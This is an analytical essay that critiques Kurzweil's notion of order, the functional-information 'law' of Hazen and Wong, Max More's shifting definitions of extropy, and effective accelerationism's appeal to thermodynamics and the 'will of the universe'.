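In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil defines order as information that fits a purpose, and he reaches this definition mostly by ruling out alternatives. He reserves "information" for data that are meaningful in some process, such as a DNA sequence in a cell or a string of bits in a computer program. Order is not the same as regularity, because a reader who has seen the first couple of digits of the regular string 01010101 learns nothing from the rest. Unpredictability is not enough either, because random noise is unpredictable but, in his view, carries no information.

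Engineers usually define information differently from Kurzweil. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, a random string carries as much information per symbol as any string can. For Kurzweil, a gene differs from noise because a cell uses the gene. His definition of information therefore refers to use even before he defines order.

More information does not mean more order. A recording of radiation levels from space contains information, but doubling the size of the file does not add order, and the better of two solutions to a problem may well involve less data. Kurzweil thinks complexity is closer to order, but simplifying sometimes serves a purpose better. For example, a theory that unites several scattered ideas is simpler than the collection it replaces. He adds that greater order has generally brought greater complexity. This is a historical claim, and it could be false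 without affecting his definition of order.

The remaining criterion for order is how well information fits a purpose. Kurzweil says that in the evolution of life, the purpose is to survive. In an evolutionary algorithm, a computer program that solves a problem by imitating evolution, the purpose is to solve the problem, for example to make money on the stock market. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil had already made the growth of this kind of order part of his law, alongside the claim that evolution speeds up.

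A thing therefore has order only relative to a purpose, unlike mass, which it has by itself. A key has a great deal of order relative to the lock it opens and none relative to a lock it doesn't fit.

### Whose purpose?

Kurzweil's measure of order includes a purpose, so a critic who says that his claim presupposes a goal is right in some sense, though that sense differs between Kurzweil's examples.

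The clearest case is his own software, which he described in *Information Technology Symposium* (Partisan Review, 2000). His programs evolve rules for investing. Each new program inherits code from two parents, and the programs compete on real market data for thousands of simulated generations. He says the survivors can outperform experienced human analysts. He cannot predict what rules the last generation will use, but he knew from the start what would count as success, because the programmers chose how to score the programs. A process with an explicit goal can still produce an unpredictable solution, and here the goal belongs to the people who wrote the program.

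Nobody chose a score for organisms, and "survival" is only a rough name for what selection favours, which is leaving descendants. Pacific salmon, for example, die soon after they spawn. If "purpose" means what selection favours, Kurzweil's measure presupposes real selected functions, such as the heart's pumping, but not that any organism, or life as a whole, is trying to reach a goal.

The purpose is harder to identify for technology. Kurzweil writes that the key to an evolutionary algorithm, and to biological and technological evolution too, is "defining the problem." The programmer defines it for an algorithm, but Kurzweil does not say who defines it for technology, and there are too many candidates. With a mobile phone, for example, the engineer wants longer battery life, the manufacturer wants customers to replace the phone in three years, the buyer wants to talk to her mother, and an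 advertiser wants the buyer's attention. The phone fits these purposes to different degrees, and a change that improves its fit to one can worsen its fit to another. Treating sales as the common purpose, by analogy with reproduction, would make "technology gains order" mean that products get better at selling, and the cigarette would then count as one of the great advances of the twentieth century.

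Kurzweil passes over this difficulty in two adjacent sentences. He writes that "the evolutionary process of technology seeks to improve capabilities", and then that innovators seek to improve things by multiples. Innovators do seek things, but if the first sentence only summarizes what they seek, it adds nothing. If it means more than that, he has not described what does the seeking. He also expects technology eventually to take full control of its own progression. Machines that designed other machines would still have to work toward some objective, so one could still ask who had defined the problem.

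Anyone who plots bacteria, brains and computers on a single rising line also chooses what the line measures. The definition therefore involves the goals of programmers, buyers, engineers and chart-makers, as well as selected functions in organisms. It would involve a final end only if "the purpose" were the same from the first cell to the latest chip. Kurzweil's own examples, survival and making money, are different purposes.

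### The argument that order increases

Kurzweil argues that order increases in an evolutionary process, and does so exponentially. He reasons from four premises, some stronger than others: the process is open to its surroundings, the disorder around it supplies variations, the process keeps the variations that fit, and each stage builds on the order of the stage before. Whether the increase is really exponential is a separate question.

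Kurzweil's account needs evolution to be an open system because the second law of thermodynamics seems to contradict it otherwise. At the symposium he called evolution a paradoxical result, since intricate structure emerges in a world that should become more disordered under the law. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent replied that he did not see what the second law had to do with the subject. The law concerns isolated systems, and people and their societies are not isolated. Kurzweil agreed that it was "not terribly relevant" to the century ahead, because the world had more than enough chaos to last that long. He thought it would become relevant only to the "ultimate destiny" of the process, after human and machine civilisation had spread beyond the earth.

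Stent was right, and Kurzweil could agree with him without weakening his own argument. The openness of a system removes an objection to the growth of order but gives no reason to expect that growth. A puddle drying in the sun, for example, is also an open system. In any case, Kurzweil had said that order in his sense is not the opposite of disorder. A working program and the same program with one fatal typing error have practically the same entropy, but only the first fits its purpose, and the second law hardly bears on that difference.

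Kurzweil treats disorder as a supply of options that evolution uses up. In biology the options come from mutations and changing environments, and in technology from human ingenuity and changing markets. He considers what would happen if the supply ran out, and answers that there is so much chaos at the quantum level that the limit lies far beyond any intelligence we can conceive of.

Selection needs variation, but more disorder does not always help. A lineage that copies its genes with too many errors loses working genes faster than selection can remove the faulty copies. The word "chaos" also covers very different things here, because a mutation arises without regard to whether it will be useful, while an inventor usually has an idea of what her invention is for. Kurzweil says that even large asteroid impacts have ended up deepening the order that evolution created. The impact that killed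 off most of the dinosaurs made room for mammals, but a much larger one could have sterilised the planet, and nothing in his argument rules that out.

As evidence, he told Stent that evolution in his computer simulations accelerates for a while and then levels off, because a simulation contains only so much chaos. Evolution on earth is open and so need not level off. But simulated evolution may also level off because the programmer has set a fixed problem. Once the population has nearly reached the best available solution, adding randomness can improve it only slightly. If so, an open environment avoids the plateau mainly by supplying new problems or new materials. Only new materials let the population's fit to the original purpose keep rising, because new problems lead it to fit a different purpose.

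Selection among the variations improves fit to current conditions. A thick coat helps in an ice age but becomes a burden when the climate warms. If conditions keep changing, a lineage can adapt continuously for a million years and be no better fitted to its conditions than when it started.

The premise that each stage builds on the last is the strongest. DNA records designs that worked, so later organisms do not have to start again. The body plans of the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, were a base on which evolution developed other organs, including elaborate brains. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and now use computers to design the next ones. This makes cumulative improvement possible, though lineages can also lose what they inherited. Tapeworms, for example, have no digestive system, although they descend from flatworms that had one.

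Together, the premises support the modest conclusion that fit to a purpose will tend to rise until it meets a limit, provided that the purpose stays much the same, variation continues, something records the successes, and selection is strong enough. Kurzweil's conclusion goes further, and his use of "exponentially" also requires a numerical measure of order, which he does not supply. The critic Edward Rothstein, who was on the same panel, found the idea of a general relation between order and chaos "extremely suggestive", but added the condition "if indeed this is something that can be formalized".

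### Can bacteria and computers share a scale?

At the symposium, Rothstein asked why the exponential growth would not run into a limit. Kurzweil began his answer by discussing the order of the evolutionary process. He admitted that it is "not necessarily trivial to define what the order is" in biological evolution, but said that one can see increasingly intricate entities, first single cells and then more complex ones. However, intricacy is a kind of complexity, which his definition had distinguished from order.

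If the purpose is survival, then by his definition order measures how well an organism's information helps it survive. Bacteria have survived for billions of years, and their genes do not obviously serve that purpose worse than ours do. *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025) quotes a long passage in which Lynch, an evolutionary geneticist, compares bacteria with organisms whose cells have a nucleus, which include all animals and plants. Organisms with nuclei do not build proteins faster or more accurately than bacteria do, and their enzymes are, if anything, slower and less accurate. They also have a lower capacity for growth, especially if they are multicellular. This does not prove that bacteria have more order than whales, since survival depends on more than speed and accuracy, but someone who wants to rank whales higher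 needs another measure.

The difficulty is smaller within technology. More calculations per second per dollar is a definite purpose that many buyers share, and by that measure computers improved enormously over the twentieth century. If Kurzweil meant only this, his claim would be well defined and true. But neither calculations per dollar nor reproductive success can measure progress in both bacteria and computers.

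A series of improvements need not lead upward if each stage is compared with the one before on a different purpose. A bicycle is better than shoes for getting down a road fast, a canoe is better than a bicycle for crossing a lake, and shoes are better than a canoe for climbing stairs, so three improvements lead back to the starting point. Perhaps a nervous system is better than none for catching food, writing is better than memory for keeping records, and a computer is better than paper for sums. These comparisons also use a different purpose each time, so they don't establish an overall rise in order.

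Measuring every system by a single capacity, such as how much information it can process, would not measure order as Kurzweil defines it, because it would count processing whether or not the processing fitted a purpose. That capacity may well have risen, but a single curve of order from bacteria to computers is undefined until someone specifies a purpose common to all of them. The purposes that are easy to specify leave out most of what happened at one end of the curve or the other.

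The problem is worse for the period before life began. The first of Kurzweil's six epochs contains atoms and molecules but no organisms, so nothing in it was selected for survival. He can say that order in his sense begins with life, but then his account of rising order leaves out the first stretch of cosmic history. His other option is to find a purpose, or something enough like one, in lifeless matter. A group of scientists has since tried something close to this, with a measure that in some ways supplies what Kurzweil's definition lacked.

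### Functional information

The biologist Jack Szostak introduced functional information in a short article in *Nature* in 2003. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025), he was dissatisfied with the standard measure, which defines a string's complexity as the length of its shortest complete description. A DNA strand made of one repeated unit scores low and a random-looking strand scores high, but the score doesn't measure whether either strand does anything in a cell. Kurzweil had a similar complaint about noise.

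Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, state the definition in general form. Choose a system, a function x, and a degree of function Eₓ, which says how well the system must perform x. Then find the fraction F(Eₓ) of all possible configurations of the system that perform x at least that well. The functional information, in bits, is

I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ).

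The smaller the fraction of possible configurations that meet a given standard of function, the more functional information each configuration that meets it has. One example is an RNA strand that binds GTP, a small molecule found in all cells. The strand's degree of function is its binding energy.

RNA strands ten units long illustrate the formula. Each unit is one of four kinds, so there are 4¹⁰, or 2²⁰ (1,048,576), possible strands. Suppose that 2¹⁰ (1,024) of them bind some target at least as tightly as we require. The fraction that pass is 2¹⁰/2²⁰, or one in 1,024, so the functional information is 10 bits. If we raise the standard until only one strand passes, the functional information rises to 20 bits, the maximum for strands of this length. If we lower the standard until every strand passes, it falls to zero. If no strand passes, it is undefined.

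If the target changes, the strand that bound the old target best may not bind the new one at all, even though the strand itself is the same. The number of strands that pass will generally change too.

A sequence with twenty bits of functional information can be easy to find. A tube containing a billion random strands of length ten would hold each possible sequence about 950 times on average, so it would almost certainly contain the best binder before any selection took place. Functional information measures how rare a success is among the possibilities, but the time needed to find one also depends on the number of trials and how the search works.

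For any one function, functional information gives the same ranking as Kurzweil's order, since a higher standard can never be easier to meet. Greater length alone does not raise either one. Functional information also has a unit, which his order lacks, and it can be measured, at least in simple cases. In experiments described by Quanta Magazine, Szostak isolated the RNA strands that bound a chosen target, mutated them, and repeated the process. The functional information of the best binders approached the theoretical maximum. He and the mineralogist Robert Hazen later simulated evolving programs whose function was to carry out computations, and functional information rose there too, sometimes in sudden jumps.

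Bits give bacteria and computers a common scale only for rarity. Ten bits of binding and ten bits of computing are equally rare in their own sets of possibilities, but they are not necessarily equally useful or equally advanced. The number of bits also depends on the set of possibilities. Suppose the strands grow from ten units to eleven, which multiplies the number of possible strands by four. If an extra unit at the end makes no difference to binding, the number of binders also grows fourfold and the functional information stays at 10 bits. If the extra unit spoils most strands, so that still only 1,024 pass, the functional information rises to 12 bits, although no strand binds any better than before.

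Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on whether it is measured in bits or in rarity. Going from 10 bits to 20 doubles the number of bits but makes the successful strands 1,024 times rarer. A steady gain of one bit a year would be linear growth in bits but exponential growth in rarity.

Functional information also depends on the environment. HIV needs an enzyme called protease to reproduce, and several drugs block it. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) reports that the protease's functional information decreases when patients receive these drugs, because the enzyme's activity falls, and increases again as resistance evolves. Successive gains from adaptation therefore need not raise the total, because the gain from resistance may only make up for the loss caused by the drugs.

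### A proposed law of increasing functional information

Hazen, the astrobiologist Michael Wong and seven co-authors think a natural law is at work here. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland et al., 2023), they propose that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They mean this to cover stars and minerals as well as organisms. In each case, many components can combine in a vast number of ways, some process keeps producing new combinations, and some combinations last longer than others.

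Wong and colleagues explain function before life in terms of persistence. A mineral persists if it is stable, or if too little energy is available to turn it into something more stable. They call this static persistence. Stars and living things show dynamic persistence, in which the material changes but a process such as fusion or metabolism continues. Any process that affects a system or its surroundings can count as a function, and selection favours it if it helps the system persist. Besides selection for static and dynamic persistence, they propose a third kind, which favours systems that can keep producing new functions.

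None of this requires a purpose in the ordinary sense. Hazen told Quanta Magazine that "function", for a rock, implies only that some selective process favours one entity over many other potential combinations. Selection for novelty need not involve foresight. Lineages that had already produced useful novelties may have outlasted others, and their descendants would then inherit whatever helped produce those novelties. The law also does not give the universe a final goal, because it allows the process to stop under some conditions. Wong and colleagues point out that mineral evolution nearly stops if a planet freezes, and that life may evolve more slowly when its environment hardly changes.

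It is less clear that something has a selected function just because it lasts longer. Quartz resists weathering better than most common minerals, which is why many beaches consist largely of quartz sand. The sea has sorted the grains, but they do not produce more grains that inherit their hardness with small variations, so improvements do not accumulate. In living things, selection works on the results of earlier selection, which is how it can build a heart. Both processes can be called "selection" as long as evidence about sorting is not treated as evidence about how hearts are built.

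Wong and colleagues reply, in effect, that minerals do build on earlier stages. About 20 minerals condensed around ageing stars, planet formation then produced others, and the earth now has more than 5,900 known kinds. The average chemical and structural information in minerals has also risen over billions of years. This is good evidence that minerals have become more diverse and intricate. Showing that their *functional* information has risen would also require working out what fraction of the possible arrangements persist at least as well, which nobody has done.

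### Is the law testable, and who chooses the function?

The physicist and astrobiologist Sara Walker told Quanta Magazine that she saw no way to test the law objectively. "What would the experiment look for? How would it be controlled?" she asked. Walker works on a rival approach, assembly theory, which measures an object by the smallest number of steps needed to build it from its parts, but her objection does not depend on that theory being right.

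Hazen concedes that functional information is impossible to calculate for most physical objects, even in principle, and that no one can quantify it for a single living cell. He compares this with the asteroid belt, whose exact motions are also too complicated to calculate, though we know them well enough to send spacecraft through. The comparison does not help him much, because astronomers can predict an asteroid's position next year within error margins and then check it, whereas a cell's functional information has no approximate value to check.

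Wong and colleagues propose a test on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, which has a dense atmosphere of nitrogen and methane and no known life. Sunlight breaks up the methane and releases hydrogen. They suggest that acetylene on the surface may form graphene, a sheet of carbon that can hold hydrogen, and that the stored hydrogen may help make new methane, which would replenish the atmosphere. NASA's planned Dragonfly mission could look for graphene. But finding it would not show that graphene had been *selected* because it stores hydrogen. Any new methane would mix into the whole atmosphere and help form other compounds as much as graphene, so something else would have to explain why graphene became more common than they did.

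The law can be tested with RNA in a laboratory, where the experimenter fixes the function and can estimate how rare success is. Unsurprisingly, it tends to hold there, because repeatedly selecting the best binders and copying them with small changes usually improves binding, and better binding means more functional information by definition. Wong and colleagues also define an evolving system as one that shows an increase in diversity, distribution and patterned behaviour over time, so to that extent any system they call "evolving" is bound to show an increase.

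The law could still be false in particular cases, so it isn't a tautology. Mutations can damage a function faster than selection repairs it. In a small population, chance can override weak selection, an effect biologists call drift. Lynch, in criticising assembly theory, stresses that evolution results from mutation, selection and drift together. This applies to the law too, so a careful version would have to state how strong selection must be.

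Functional information also depends on which function one chooses. Any strand of RNA, however useless, is the best possible at some function, such as sticking to a probe that matches it exactly, so every strand of length ten can score 20 bits at something. Wong and colleagues answer that dependence on context does not make functional information subjective, because one can specify the context objectively. They are right that two people who agree on the function, the degree of function, the environment and the set of possible configurations should get the same answer. But this does not explain why they should track that function rather than another.

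In living things, selection often determines which function to measure. If a virus survives treatment because its protease still works, the protease's activity is the relevant function, whatever the observer's interests. But selected functions change. Wong and colleagues note that feathers may have served for warmth and display before they helped in flight. A biologist who follows one function through time may see it decline, while one who switches to each new function has to explain why the measurements belong on one curve. Adding up all the functions is not possible either, since, as the theorist Stuart Kauffman argues, an object's possible uses are unlimited and future ones cannot be listed in advance.

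*The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* adopts the term "selection for function" but warns that "function" may be misleading when the subject is disease. For example, tumour cells that come to resist chemotherapy may have gained functional information, if the function is persisting in the presence of the drug, but their resistance harms the patient.

### Parasites, and a second arrow of time

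Lynch (2025), in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, attacks both the proposed law and assembly theory. He complains that the law lacks useful definitions of function and information and has no method or data to support it. Wong and colleagues do state that no data underlie their paper. The complaint about definitions is fair for cells and planets but too strong for RNA, where the formula works.

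He also argues that natural selection does not always increase complexity. Many parasites have evolved simpler genomes, and animals have lost the ability to make several amino acids. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who runs Why Evolution Is True, regards fleas and tapeworms as an immediate refutation. They do refute a law that every lineage becomes more complex, but Wong and colleagues had allowed for such cases. In their account, functions that are not under selection may decline, and a shorter genome, such as a tapeworm's, may have lost some functions yet carry more functional information for the function that selection favours.

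The reply works, but it makes the law much less interesting. If a tapeworm that loses its gut and an ape that gains a larger brain both count as increases, the law does not predict that complexity will rise, let alone intelligence. Kurzweil left the same gap when he said that order sometimes increases through simplification. Quanta Magazine still presents the law as implying that life, once it exists, is bound to become more complex. Wong and colleagues also introduce their proposal by remarking that the classical laws of physics include no law of increasing complexity.

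Root-Bernstein (2024), in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, objects to the idea that evolution has either a drive or a destination. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues answer that complexity can increase while the world remains full of simple things, and that their view is not centred on human beings, which addresses the suspicion that they put humanity at the top of a ladder. But they still claim that complexity increases, and the formula for functional information does not establish that.

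Other writers have made the law sound more directional than its wording implies. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* presents it as showing that "life progresses toward" states of greater integration and coordination, but the original states only a condition and a consequence. Hazen and Wong's book for general readers, *Time's Second Arrow* (2026), sets the growth of complexity beside the second law's tendency to disorder, and Carnegie Science quotes their contention that evolution has been "in play since the Big Bang". But an arrow of time should point the same way whatever the conditions. The functional information of HIV protease fell when patients started taking the drugs, whereas the entropy of an isolated system does not fall by any noticeable amount under any conditions.

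## Extropy and arguments from thermodynamics

Max More, who made the word "extropy" well known, spent much of the 1990s explaining that it does not name a physical quantity that evolution increases. Readers of transhumanist texts might expect such a quantity because the word looks like the opposite of "entropy" and sounds like a name for whatever a second arrow of time would measure. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began in 2022 and shares many of More's hopes, does appeal to physics, and it reaches a very different kind of goal.

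### How extropy lost its units

More was president of the Extropy Institute, whose supporters, the Extropians, argued about the long-run future on an internet mailing list. In July 1996 he posted version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* to the list. It defined extropy as "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth" (More, 1996). Extropianism was the philosophy that sought to increase extropy.

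In a reply the next day, also headed *The Extropian Principles*, Lyle Burkhead (1996) asked, "Measure? in what units?" A single measure of eight things needs some way of adding them up. Suppose a country's people become better educated while half of its languages die out. Information has presumably risen and diversity has fallen, but the definition doesn't determine whether extropy has gone up or down.

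Burkhead also asked why anyone should want more of these things, even if they could all be measured. He could understand wanting more intelligence, but not wanting more experience regardless of its kind, or growth "no matter what". He thought philosophers should find out what the world is like before deciding what to do about it.

In *Re: The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) conceded the point about units. He said he had never meant extropy as a technical term, or as the exact opposite of entropy in physics or information theory. He thought some of what it covered might be measurable, but not extropy as a whole, and he suggested replacing "measure" with "extent".

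More took the other question item by item. By "growth" he had meant mainly personal growth, and by "energy" mainly personal energy, which "vitality" already covered. He dropped "experience" as too vague. He had meant experience "of extropic kinds", but he saw that saying so would make the definition partly circular. The same problem affects other items, since people can use intelligence to swindle and vitality to bully. He evidently wanted the good kinds of each, and he relied on readers to know which those were.

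By December, More had removed "measure" from his definition of extropy because it implied a metric. More (1996), in *The current definition of "extropy"*, warned against "pseudo-precision" and called extropy a metaphor for the kinds of things Extropians value. (He credited the word to Tom Morrow, who had coined it after discussions with him.) Scientists who wanted a term for the inverse of entropy already had "negentropy". More (1997), in *Re: Extropy and Life*, doubted that information had an objective definition, because he thought a signal conveys information only when a mind takes it in.

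The definition of extropy changed between versions of *The Extropian Principles*. Version 3.0 (More, 1998) defined it as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". Version 3.11 narrowed "system" to living or organizational systems, dropped "information", replaced "order" with "functional order", and added a drive for improvement to the capacity for it. Functional order, like functional information, depends on which function is chosen.

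The most important change in *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) is a usage note explaining that extropy is a metaphor for everything that contributes to our flourishing, not "a real entity or force". By "extropy seeks", More means that people seek something insofar as they act on the principles.

This answers Burkhead's first question by withdrawing the claim that prompted it. It also makes "we should increase extropy" nearly true by definition, since few people object to flourishing, and leaves people to argue about what flourishing consists of. But without a measure, nobody can show that extropy has risen over the history of life. In 1996 More wrote as if it had, saying he wanted to quicken "this evolutionary process of expanding extropy". Version 3.0 keeps most of that sentence but leaves out "of expanding extropy".

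### A direction without a destination

The first principle in version 2.6 was Boundless Expansion, which More renamed Perpetual Progress in version 3.0. Under both names, the principle was to seek more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness, to live much longer, and to keep overcoming limits. Like the aim of always learning more, it sets a direction but no endpoint. More applied the same idea to society by proposing "extropia" in place of utopia. He explained the term in 2003 as "ever-receding stretch goals for society".

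Max More described the past as an ascent. In every version, mindless matter gives rise to life, life to more powerful brains, and human beings to faster change, and people have the opportunity to raise evolution "to new peaks". He describes a direction in evolution and values it, but nothing in his account requires the ascent to continue. His forecasts also became more cautious. In 1996 he wrote that the future "will bring" a departure from Earth, in 1998 that Extropians "expect" life to move beyond it, and in 2003 that life is "likely" to do so.

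More also insisted that people would have to achieve progress themselves. He defined faith in a better future as confidence that an external force, such as God, the state or extraterrestrials, would solve our problems, and he thought it made people passive. Some of his own optimism looks like faith too, such as his assurance that "the unknown will yield to the ingenious mind". If he is wrong about that, perpetual progress will be harder to achieve than he thought, but people can still want it.

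Spontaneous order, another principle of version 2.6, is order that arises from many separate actions without a central plan. More's examples include biological evolution, ecosystems, brains and above all free markets, in which prices carry more information than any group of experts could gather. An economy can therefore be orderly without having a purpose of its own.

The 1996 text did make one bold forecast about history, that "we are evolving away from" tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism and democracy toward a system in which autonomous agents share power. In version 3.0, More replaced Spontaneous Order with a principle called Open Society, which favours many small voluntary experiments over a central plan. He dropped the forecast and said that Extropians were not attached to any economic structure as an ultimate end.

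Later versions of extropianism thus presuppose a goal only in the sense that an engineer has one. People adopt the goal and can revise or abandon it, and it has no final state. These versions do not attribute a goal to the cosmos.

### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began as a loose group of writers on the internet. Its basic text is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published under pseudonyms. "Beff Jezos" turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who also founded the computing company Extropic.

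Jezos and bayeslord start from free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. They say that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. Living things capture free energy, and more of them capture it faster, which is supposed to explain why life replicates. Intelligence helps living things find further resources. States and companies, which they call "meta-organisms", compete for resources in their turn, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whichever of them are useful to civilisation. (They credit the philosopher Nick Land with this view of capitalism. According to *The no-human future* (2026), Land glimpsed something much darker in acceleration than the technologists who have taken up the word.)

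One goal of e/acc is to speed up this process and so follow the "will of the universe". Jezos and bayeslord put that phrase in quotation marks, so they may not mean it literally, but they use it to say what people should do, and a mere figure of speech could not do that. They also describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and as hastening its "asymptotic limit", which they call the technocapital singularity. This is the kind of faith that More had rejected. An asymptotic limit is a state that a process approaches ever more closely, which makes it much more like a final end than More's receding goals are.

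They first say that the universe favours turning free energy into *entropy*, but when they describe the movement's aim, they say that civilisations turn free energy into *utility*. Physicists can define and often measure the entropy that a process produces, but utility does not appear in any law of thermodynamics. A bonfire and a hospital boiler may produce the same amount of entropy from the same fuel, even though the boiler is more useful.

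### What dissipative adaptation shows

The physics comes from Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) examines what physically distinguishes a thing that is well adapted to its surroundings from one that is not. It studies driven systems, in which an outside force keeps doing work on many particles, and argues that they have a general tendency to organise themselves into states that form through "exceptionally reliable absorption and dissipation of work energy". Dissipating work means turning it into heat that flows away.

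*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains how the derivation works. It starts from a relation that the physicist G. E. Crooks published in 1999. For a given path from one exact state to another,

P(backward) / P(forward) = e^(−ΔS),

where ΔS is the entropy that the forward process adds to the surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. Suppose a billiard ball with two joules of energy rolls to a stop on a table at room temperature. It adds about 5 × 10²⁰ of these units, so the chance that the warmed cloth will kick the ball back along its path is e raised to minus that number, which for all practical purposes is zero.

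People usually observe something like "a thousand bacteria in this dish", which is compatible with a vast number of exact states. England therefore averages e^(−ΔS) over all the paths between two observable states, and includes in ΔS any change in the entropy of the system itself. If a system starts in state A and can end in either B or C, dividing the relation for one outcome by the relation for the other gives the relative odds of B and C. The logarithm of these odds is a sum of four terms. B gains an advantage over C if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if it reverts more easily to A, if the system dissipates more work on average in reaching it, and if the amount dissipated varies less.

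Consistency matters because the average is taken over e^(−ΔS), which gives paths that dissipate little far more weight than the others. Suppose half the paths to B dissipate 100 units and the other half dissipate none, while every path to C dissipates 10. Average dissipation is 50 for B and 10 for C, yet C is about 11,000 times as likely if the two are otherwise equal. This is why Perunov and colleagues speak of *reliable* dissipation, and a tendency toward it is not the same as a tendency to maximize dissipation.

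The LessWrong essay finds no error in the mathematics but questions whether it predicts much about life. Sunlight falling on a patch of soil ends up as heat whether or not a tree grows there, although a tree stores some of the energy for a while. Dissipation therefore hardly favours either case, and the bare patch has the advantage of being closer to equilibrium.

The same difficulty arises for a whole planet. Mercury is much smaller than Earth but closer to the sun, so it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total, yet it has no life. The two planets differ in chemistry and temperature, which enter the formula through the terms for equilibrium and reversal, but nobody can calculate those terms for a planet. To find out whether life could arise on a planet, one would still have to study its chemistry.

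The result doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it. Life also compares poorly with other processes if the only measure is how much entropy they produce. Black holes contain far more entropy than all the stars, gas and living things in the observable universe, and a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. By the essay's calculation, dropping a supply of nutrients into any realistic stellar black hole would produce more entropy than bacteria could by feeding on those nutrients for any number of generations.

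A defender of e/acc could limit the claimed tendency to Earth, which does meet England's conditions. People have also released some energy that might otherwise have stayed stored, most clearly by splitting uranium. But they began doing that only in the 1940s, so it cannot explain why life, brains and markets arose.

### From what physics favours to what people should do

Even much better physics would leave a gap between a tendency and a duty. Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

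- Driven matter tends toward states that capture and dissipate energy reliably.
- Larger and more intelligent civilisations are the states toward which this tendency leads.
- People ought to promote whatever matter tends toward.
- People's efforts affect whether, or how soon, matter gets there.

If all four claims are true, people should promote larger and more intelligent civilisations. England's work supports the claim about driven matter, other things being equal. The tree, Mercury and the black holes count against the claim about civilisations.

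The premise about what people ought to do faces an objection that goes back to David Hume, that a description of how things are does not by itself imply how they ought to be. A reader's comment under the e/acc notes illustrates this with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that it is the will of the universe that her body decay and feed younger living things. He spends the appointment explaining nitrogen mineralization. His chemistry may be correct, but it gives her no reason to go without treatment.

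A determined supporter could accept such consequences. In *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)*, a commenter imagines a supporter who says that increasing entropy is the true goal of the universe, and that people rebelled against it when they came to want love, friendship and survival. This position is consistent, but it gives people who want those things no reason to stop wanting them.

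More often, supporters seem to argue that resistance is useless. According to a critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, when people accuse them of the naturalistic fallacy (inferring that something is good because it is natural), they reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. That would be a reason not to try to prevent the outcome altogether, but not a reason to bring it about sooner. Delaying an inevitable outcome can still be worthwhile, which is why most people see a doctor even though they will eventually die.

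The reply is also open to the objection that a real law of nature holds without anyone's help. As the LessWrong essay points out, someone thrown out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. A movement to promote bigger and smarter civilisations is unnecessary if physics guarantees them, and if people can choose otherwise, the tendency cannot be that strong.

The defenders have a good answer to this. Thermodynamics determines which changes can happen by themselves but not how fast they happen. At ordinary pressure graphite is more stable than diamond, yet diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. Chemists use catalysts to speed up favoured reactions, and people could likewise speed up a slow change. The tendency might even work through their efforts, as a rise in prices works through the bids of buyers. But if people can speed the process up, they can presumably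 also slow it down or steer it, and the tendency does not settle which they should do.

The best reply to the is-ought objection is to add a value from outside physics. A commenter who defends Jezos in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports that he thinks a world with less consciousness has lower value than a world with more. The notes include a similar but conditional claim that *if* one wants more intelligence in the universe, it is a mistake to stay attached to the human body. Hume's objection does not apply to this kind of argument, because its premise is something people value and its conclusion is about how to get more of it. Physics is then needed only to show which futures are possible or likely.

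The argument now depends on whether growth would bring more consciousness. Jezos and bayeslord say that it would, because "zombie" intelligences, which lack consciousness, would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no calculation or experiment to support this. If an unconscious system could capture energy just as well with fewer resources, then by their own principle it would have the advantage, and anyone who values consciousness would have a reason to resist the tendency.

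Another of their arguments does not depend on a cosmic will. They argue that central planners rely on models too simple for a complex society, and that competition among many different approaches works better. This is close to More's view of spontaneous order. They support it with Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, according to which selection raises average fitness faster when heritable fitness varies more. Applying the theorem to companies is at best an analogy. Even if the analogy holds, "fitness" would mean success at surviving and spreading, which a company can achieve by making people's lives worse.

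The investor Joe Lonsdale presents e/acc as a cultural counterforce to movements that spread distrust of technology. He argues that people tend to build what they have learned to imagine from stories. That may well be a sensible reason to write hopeful science fiction, but it doesn't depend on Jeremy England's work in physics.

### What extropians made of it

In November 2024 More announced an essay on effective accelerationism (e/acc) in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. In his summary, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he says that e/acc has unacknowledged roots in extropian thought and criticises its call to follow the will of the universe, but concludes that the movement is "more right than wrong". He can consistently share most of its aims without accepting its reason for them. He also sketched his own version, "longevity accelerationism", which would put longer life first.

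More also objected to how e/acc contrasts itself with transhumanism. The e/acc notes say that, unlike transhumanists, the movement has no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence and life. This is a strange contrast to draw with Extropians, who in their 1996 principles already looked forward to merging with intelligent machines and moving people's personalities out of their biological bodies.

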